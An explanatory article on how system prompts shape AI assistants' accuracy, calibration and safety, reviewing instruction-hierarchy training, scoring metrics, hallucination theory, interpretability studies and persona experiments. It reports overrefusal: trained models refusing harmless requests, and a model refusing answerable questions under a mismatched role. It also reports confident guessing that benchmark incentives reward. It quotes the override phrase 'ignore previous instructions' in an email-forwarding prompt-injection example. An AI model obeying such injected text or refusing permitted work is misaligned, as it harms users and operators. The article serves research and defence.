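# How far system prompts improve the accuracy, calibration and safety of AI assistants

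## What a system prompt is and how accuracy and calibration are measured

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator of an AI assistant places before a conversation, and that the underlying model is trained to treat as standing instructions. It usually gives the assistant a name and a job, sets its tone, lists the tools it can use and rules out some subjects. Most users never see it. It is easy to change, and changes take effect with the next message, so it is an appealing way to try to fix an assistant that makes things up, sounds too sure of itself or gives dangerous advice. Whether such fixes work depends partly on how much a prompt can change a model's behavior and partly on how "better answers" is defined, since the same prompt can improve one measure and worsen another.

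### One text with marked roles

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which take in a sequence of text and continue it a fragment at a time. The model receives a whole chat as one sequence. Software joins the messages end to end and adds special markers to show where each begins and what role it has. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, lists the usual types of message: system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs, and the outputs of tools such as a web search.

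In a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, the model's input starts with a marker for the system role and the pharmacy's instructions, which are the system prompt. A marker for the user role and the customer's question follow, and the input ends with a marker for the assistant role, after which the model starts to write. When the customer replies, the software adds the new messages at the end, so the system prompt stays at the top.

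The markers alone do not make a model put the system prompt first. Wallace and colleagues argued in 2024 that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. An email assistant, for example, might obey a message that said "ignore previous instructions" and told it to forward the whole inbox. The OpenAI team therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system text above user text, and user text above tool outputs, using two kinds of example. When the instructions were compatible, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed them in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as if it had read the whole request. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Defence against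 attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but the trained model also refused some harmless requests.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, used a newer training set to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Models therefore learn through training to give the system prompt priority, but they sometimes fail to do so, and nothing in the software enforces it.

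Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any text. A system prompt leaves them unchanged. In symbols, the model computes

p(answer | system prompt, question; weights)

and the prompt's writer controls only the first item after the bar. One step in the 2024 training procedure makes the difference concrete. For tasks such as summarising a text, the team first added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions inside the text as data. It collected the answers, threw out those in which the planted instruction had worked anyway, and then trained the model on the rest with the extra message removed. After that the model behaved as if the message were there, because training had moved its effect into the weights. A prompt cannot do this by itself. Delete it, and the next conversation starts from the same model as before.

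### Who writes it, and whose instructions win

The lab that makes a model writes the system prompt for its own chat app. A business that builds a product on the model writes one for that product. Users can also add standing requests in a settings field that many apps call custom instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses "system" for messages from OpenAI and "developer" for messages from the business that builds the product. Both are system prompts in the ordinary sense. A conversation can contain both, and the business may not know that OpenAI's is there. The Spec ranks them, along with everything else the model reads, as follows.

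| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | Root |
| Developer | The business, in a developer message, or defaults in the Spec | Root, system |
| User | The end user, or defaults in the Spec | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
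| No authority | Tool outputs, earlier replies, quoted text, images | Counts only as information, unless a higher level gives it authority |

When two messages have the same level of authority, the later one takes precedence. Custom instructions come from an end user, so under these definitions the business's prompt overrides them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives examples of both a fixed rule and an adjustable default. Users cannot override the rule against helping with a bomb, but they can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a roast.

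The current version of the Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the company's guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged", apart from changes of emphasis and the demotion of the principle about controlling the side effects of actions from root to user level.

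One addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is relevant to accuracy. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, preferences that the model infers from context, such as its memory of earlier chats, must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a business writes "state your doubts", a remembered hint that the user likes confident answers should not override that instruction. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

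### Four types of instruction

Most of the lines that people write in the hope of better answers belong to one of four types:

- Role: "You are an experienced hospital pharmacist." Researchers call this a persona prompt.
- Caution: "The question may contain false details. Check them before you answer." This is one form of mitigation prompt, a short addition meant to reduce errors.
- Permission to abstain: "If you are not sure, say 'I don't know'."
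- Use of sources: "Answer only from the documents below, and name the passage you relied on."

A more precise way to permit abstention is to give the assistant a confidence threshold and a matching scoring rule: "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns nothing." If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above 0.75.

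Unlike the other lines, the one about sources depends on a step outside the prompt, which engineers call retrieval, to fetch the documents.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model gets R right and W wrong and declines the rest. Declining is abstention. Then:

- accuracy = R ÷ N
- coverage = (R + W) ÷ N, the share of questions the model chooses to answer
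- false-answer rate = W ÷ (R + W), the share of the answers given that are wrong

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining to answer lowers it as much as a mistake does. A prompt that makes a model decline more often can therefore lower both the false-answer rate and accuracy. A reader who sees only the false-answer rate will think the prompt succeeded, while one who sees only accuracy will think it failed.

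A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, such as an invented court case with a convincing citation. A wrong guess that the model labels as a guess is an error but not a hallucination, and the label gives the reader some warning.

### Calibration, with an example

That warning is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a set of answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to have the model write one beside its answer, which is called verbalised confidence.

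The two common scores are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. ECE is calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, without grouping, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both scores.

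Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets 6 of the first ten and 5 of the second ten right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10, and because the groups are the same size, ECE is their average, 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer in the first group adds 0.1² and each wrong one adds 0.9², for a total of 3.3. The second group adds 2.6 in the same way, so the Brier score is 5.9 ÷ 20, or 0.295.

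Now lower every confidence by 20 points and leave the answers alone.

| | As first stated | Lowered by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence where 6 of 10 are right | 90% | 70% |
| Confidence where 5 of 10 are right | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.295 | 0.255 |
| Telling right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

ECE has halved, although no answer has improved. The second group has gone from overconfident to underconfident, but ECE doesn't show this because it ignores the sign of the gap. The Brier score also falls, entirely because calibration has improved. The average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers drops from 0.05 to 0.01. The remaining 0.245 of the score depends only on how right and wrong answers are spread over the two groups, which has not changed.

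The last row of the table measures a separate ability, that of giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It shows how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Of the 11 × 9 = 99 possible pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 30 and the lower in 20, and the two tie in 49. This gives 0.55, barely better than chance. The measure is called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence cannot change it, because the order stays the same.

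If the model went further and gave 55% as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.2475, better than in either column of the table. But that figure wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Because ECE can be low even when the confidence figures give no indication of where the errors are, an instruction to sound less sure can improve the calibration score without helping the reader.

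Abstention helps only when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a 75% confidence threshold and the original confidences, the model would answer the ten questions in the first group and decline the other ten, reducing coverage to 50%. The false-answer rate would fall only from 45% to 40%, while accuracy would fall from 55% to 30%, because the model would withhold five right answers along with five wrong ones. After the 20-point cut in confidence, the model would answer no questions at the same threshold.

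### System message or user message

Many experiments that people cite on system prompts put the instruction in the user message, next to the question. It is hard to tell whether this placement matters, because moving the instruction from one message to the other usually changes both its role marker and its distance from the question.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the effect of a note's role from the effect of its position for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions on which the model's unaided error rate was about 1%. Ni inserted a note naming a wrong answer, sometimes with a persuasive false argument, at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or after the answer options. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user message changes its role but keeps it before the question. This raised the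 error rate by 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 points for the note with the argument. Moving the note within the user message, from before the question to after the options, changed the error rate by 7.8 and 27.3 points respectively. The bare note caused more errors after the options, while the note with the argument caused more before the question. On this evidence, comparing a system note with a note placed after the question mostly measures the effect of position.

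But Ni's notes were false claims about single answers, and the results may differ for rules of conduct. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 rules for writing a short essay, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user message with the system prompt empty. With 160 rules, putting them in the user message instead of the system prompt raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the effect varied by model, these results provide no general correction for applying findings from one kind of message to the other.

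Eliav measured whether models obeyed rules, but a model can obey every rule and still get its facts wrong. Task success is closer to accuracy. In *SCOPE* (2025), an AI agent solved 32.73% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, without added guidelines, 41.21% with guidelines in the user prompt and 46.06% with them in the system prompt. The agent made fewer errors along the way when the guidelines were in the user prompt, however. *SCOPE* tentatively explains this by suggesting that the agent followed them too strictly there and gave up early. Placement can also affect bias. In *Position is Power* (2025), models described demographic groups to different audiences, and naming the audience in the system prompt generally produced more bias than naming it in the user prompt. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

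Even splitting text into separate messages can change which part a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families two conflicting lines, one from the user and one from a memory note. The models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of decided cases when both lines were in a single message, but in only 23% to 63% when the lines were sent as two messages.

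Whether an instruction is in the system prompt or the user message matters most when the user challenges it. In a typical benchmark, the researcher writes both the instruction and the question, and they don't conflict, so the order of authority has no effect. Testing the instruction in a user message may then be a fair substitute for testing it in a system prompt, apart from the differences above. In a deployed product, the user can dispute the instruction, paste in a document that contradicts it, or demand a straight answer. An instruction in the user message has the same rank as those demands, and under OpenAI's ordering the later message takes precedence. If the model stopped following the instruction there, that would be little evidence of how it would treat the same instruction in a system prompt.

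The system role also doesn't protect every line equally. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to keep the roles apart stopped doing so reliably when general text, such as "Safeguard truth and accuracy", came before the key instruction in its system prompt. The same text did much less harm when placed after the key instruction.

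## Theory and model internals: what an instruction can and cannot change

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, so it gives the model no information about the world beyond the facts written into it. An instruction such as "be accurate" contains no such facts. However, a single sentence can greatly change what the model does when it is unsure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper written mostly at OpenAI. They put the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to two OpenAI models, first alone and then with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only right answers earn credit. The instruction came after the question, in the user message.

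| | Right | Wrong | No answer | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 62 more than before and got about 6 more right, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points, although the model had gained no knowledge. The line made little difference to o4-mini, which was already guessing.

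### Why pretrained models make things up

The same paper offers a theory of how pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The theory's central claim is that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text.

Call a text an error if it contains a falsehood, and valid otherwise. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which is which. Any language model can double as a classifier for this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

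rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the total that the training data give them.

In the proof, the classifier can fail in two ways. It can accept an error, which means the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generated errors as to the classifier's error rate. The classifier can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model must give the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training data do. The valid texts there can have a probability of at most 1/|E|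 each, and the rest of that total goes to errors.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model might give each date a probability of 1/365, leaving out leap years. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, which makes up half the test. The classifier's error rate is therefore 1/2, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

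A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in a training set to estimate how much the set lacks. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who have not appeared at all. The theorem implies that a pretrained model's error rate on facts of this kind is at least the share seen once, minus small corrections, so the model in this example should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

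This result rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should make matters worse.
- Questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training.
- The answers follow no pattern, and there is only one way to write each.
- The model is calibrated in the sense of a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce.

Adding honest statements of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound. The bound also does not explain every fabrication. Models have often made up references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. They explain mistakes in counting letters the same way, since models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

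Above all, the bound applies to pretrained models that imitate their training text well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but imitates human writing badly. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. An assistant that may decline a question or look up the answer is not subject to the 20% floor. For someone writing a system prompt, the theorem is most useful for showing that unaided answers are least reliable on rare facts that follow no pattern.

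### Why the habit of guessing survives

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. If only right answers earn credit, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Since developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, they end up favoring models that guess.

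This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not trace any particular training decision to a leaderboard. GPT-5-mini abstains often, which shows that a developer can train a model to do so despite those incentives. But if a model still tends to guess, permission to abstain may not be enough to stop it. The earlier version of the paper describes a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told, in the user message, to give the date only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

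### When a model should answer

The scoring rule with a 75% threshold, under which a wrong answer loses 3 points, is one case of a general formula. If a wrong answer loses L points, while a right one still earns 1 and an abstention nothing, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

points. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average points at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
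|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 3 points and decline when it is 9.

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that states its scoring rule. Instead of deducting L points for a wrong answer, the rule can give partial credit, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. The model should then answer only if p, its probability of being right, is above t. When t equals L ÷ (1 + L), the best choice is always the same under both versions, because one set of scores is the other rescaled.

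The instruction "be careful" doesn't specify L, the penalty for a wrong answer, and neither does the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. As the *Nature* paper notes, the Spec ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any positive penalty fits that ranking. The appropriate penalty depends on the stakes, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm and a wrong guess about an elevator's load limit could do a lot.

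Obeying a threshold requires three things of a model and its setting:

- Abstention must be available. A form with no "I don't know" option takes it away, as does another line in the prompt that demands an answer every time.
- The model must apply the threshold to a probability. "Only if you are sure" contains no number, and if a model writes "90%" beside almost everything, that figure is not a probability of being right.
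- The model must have a usable estimate of that probability, and the estimate must determine whether it answers.

A prompt can give a model the option to abstain and a confidence threshold for answering, but it cannot create the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Knowing more does not necessarily improve this estimate. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Researchers have to examine models' internals to find out whether they have such an estimate and use it.

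### What system prompts change inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A system prompt changes these activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations, compare them between prompts and alter them while the model runs.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this for 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They gave each model 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and with no prompt. For each layer, they scored the similarity between the activations with and without the prompt, where 1 means the same structure, and counted the layer as changed if the score was below 0.95. The averages below are for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

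| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject expert | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

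Prompts that demand an unusual style have the deepest effect. Subject-expert roles, such as physicist or doctor, which people assign in the hope of better answers, had an effect about half as large, and it varied widely from model to model.

Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions are represented inside models but have only a shallow effect. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the activations at any layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average. They see the shallow effect as a reason why users can talk models out of such rules. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, where a rule against helping with violence or hacking rarely applies. They also found that "You have no restrictions" changed almost the same layers by almost the same amounts as the safety prompts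 did, with a correlation of 0.997, but two prompts can change a layer by the same amount in opposite directions. When they replaced activations to test for cause and effect, they measured how much of the output looked like computer code. Their evidence is strongest for style and format, and they did not test factual accuracy.

Role prompts seem to put a model into a distinct state. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) used system prompts to assign six occupations to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each occupation, they recorded the model's activations on a question and subtracted its activations on the same question under the default prompt. They computed 30 of these "role vectors" per role, and each was closest to the average for its own role. The method even separated a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law, whose vectors were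 about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama.

However, a distinct internal state does not guarantee distinct behavior. Adding the vector to the activations, without a role prompt, raised the share of Qwen's answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%. In Llama, the gain was at most 7 percentage points, although its vectors were just as stable. The vector alone did not outperform an ordinary role prompt in either model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored only how well each answer suited the role and whether it was coherent, so these results don't show whether a model in its "lawyer" state answers legal questions more accurately.

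### Knowing and saying

Calibration depends on a different pair of internal signals, one for how likely the model is to be right and one for how confident it says it is. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They put their instructions in the same block of text as the question, not in a system message.

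To find the first signal, they had the model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict this rate. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. So the model contained a usable estimate of its accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of being right.

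The weights of each probe define a direction among the activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and for these two it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model. Moving the activations along the confidence direction would therefore change the model's stated confidence while hardly affecting the accuracy signal. A small cosine is weak evidence by itself, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets. The two signals thus show no special alignment, although one would expect alignment if the stated confidence were a direct report of the accuracy signal.

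The relationship between the two directions also depended on the request. A second analysis defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the directions rose to 0.26. When it was told to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions partly opposed each other. A system prompt instruction to give a confidence figure with every answer resembles this joint request, although many such prompts put the figure after the answer.

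Wording can easily change the confidence a model states. Notes added to the confidence question pushed the figure up or down, and for the same question it could range from below 25% to above 75%. Making it match accuracy was much harder. SteerConf, an earlier method, combines answers to cautious and confident prompts. Compared with the models' unaided figures on a set of mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 35.1 to 24.3 points in Mistral and from 36.0 to 19.5 in Qwen, but raised it from 14.9 to 46.3 in Llama. The Brier score got worse in all three. A different approach, reading the accuracy signal and adjusting the activations to match it, reduced ECE to between 3.3 and 10.7 points and improved the Brier score in every model. The models held information that could improve calibration, but using it took access to the activations, which a prompt writer does not have.

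Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the source of inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with a further check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the team replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They focused on cases where this swap lowered the model's confidence and looked for the components responsible. Most were in the middle and late layers, and largely the same ones turned up across different sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important of more than half a million connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

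According to Zhao and colleagues, this circuit responds to the model having committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. That would explain why a model can be as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. It is probably only part of the explanation, since Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's own words. Weakening the circuit cut ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama, but a lower ECE alone does not prove that the models' confidence began to track correctness.

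### Committing and abstaining

A model also either answers a question or abstains. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used answerable questions, questions with no definite answer, and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know".

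The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The components that promote an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention mostly act in late layers and are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push toward answering.

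Moderately strengthening the abstention components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised wrongful abstentions, on questions the models could have answered, from 32.0% to 41.5%. An instruction to be more cautious may well involve a similar trade-off, although the experiment did not vary the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the circuit and decide whether to answer. It chose correctly 12.2 points more often than the model's own leaning did, and wrongful abstentions fell to 12.7%. The study did not cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as a misremembered date.

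### From small open models to frontier ones

These researchers examined the internals only of models with public weights, most of which have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot examine the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models in this way. Usama and Chang decline to extrapolate beyond the sizes they measured, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether accuracy and stated confidence remain separate in larger models.

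Trends across the tested model sizes leave it unclear how far these findings apply to frontier models. In the Qwen family, the share of layers that system prompts changed levelled off at about 20% between 14 and 72 billion parameters. In the Llama family, it rose from 36% at 3 billion to 64% at 70 billion. Larger models in the abstention study were generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, and the small network that read the circuit also worked on models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. These last two results suggest that frontier models may have better internal estimates, but not that their stated confidence fully reflects them. Frontier assistants also often reason at length before replying, which could strengthen or weaken the link between internal estimates and stated confidence.

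The small models are therefore better evidence of how an instruction can fail than of how often it fails in a current product. To measure how often, researchers have to test frontier models. When Kalai and colleagues told four of them the scoring rules, the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

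## Benchmark experiments on factual accuracy

Telling a model how its answers will be scored changes which questions it answers, but most advice about system prompts aims to get more answers right. People tell models that they are experts, promise them tips, threaten them, or ask them to think step by step or be brief. Researchers test such an instruction by running the same questions with and without it and comparing the scores. In most of these tests, general instructions have changed average accuracy very little, and several of the clearer effects are drops in accuracy.

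### Expert roles

Developer guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested giving a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, tested 162 roles in the system prompts of models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. On average, the roles did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy considerably, but the study's methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than picking at random. The hindsight result is weak evidence that a right role exists for each question, because keeping the best of 162 attempts would raise the score even if the roles only added noise.

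In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School repeated the test with harder questions and newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the subject score 65%. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, and the team used 300 of its questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The system prompt was always "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", so the roles evidently went in the user message, and even the baseline told the model it was intelligent.

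On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline in any model. The only significant gain came from the role of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. The team treats this as a quirk of that model, and among dozens of comparisons a few will look significant by chance. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles produced no significant gain in five of the six models, and the team counted nine significant losses. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, and it did so with all five expert roles, gaining 8.9 points with the engineer role.

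Roles that implied ignorance had a clearer effect. The layperson, young child and toddler roles all lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. Matching the expert role to the subject did not help, but a mismatch sometimes hurt performance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. A business that gives a general assistant a narrow job title may therefore cause it to refuse questions it could have answered.

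Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found larger losses in smaller models. They wrote 12 personas at three lengths and tested them on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. In their main comparison, the shortest personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest to 66.3%. The effect varied widely by model. The table compares each model's default system prompt with an expert persona matched to the task.

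| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, expert | Harmful requests refused, default | Harmful requests refused, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but they did not test this directly. At least part of Llama's fall in accuracy probably has another cause. Its score on social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Poor recall alone would not push the score below chance, but replies that the scoring software could not read, or a tendency to choose one letter, might.

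The personas also changed scores for open-ended answers on MT-Bench, where another model grades replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the average for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered the average for coding by 0.65. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

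The placement of the persona mattered most in Llama, the model that Hu and colleagues regard as the most strongly trained to follow system prompts. In Llama, a persona helped more and did less damage in the system prompt than in the user message. Placement made little difference in Qwen and Mixtral.

*Principled Personas* (2025) tested expert roles across a range of tasks and models and found that they often helped or left performance unchanged, and only occasionally harmed it. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favorite color, were a more consistent problem and frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Telling the models how to treat such details made the most capable ones more robust but often failed with smaller ones. Together with the gains in Gemini 2.0 Flash, these results show that expert roles can help, but they don't let a developer predict when. Giving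 an assistant an irrelevant backstory also carries some risk.

### Threats, tips and tone

Users also try to motivate models with threats or offers of tips, but neither significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks, according to summaries in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Results on individual questions sometimes changed a great deal, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

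In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times, beginning the user message with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question." The choice of wording changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all 198 questions, the differences largely cancelled out, although GPT-4o-mini did better with "please" on one measure.

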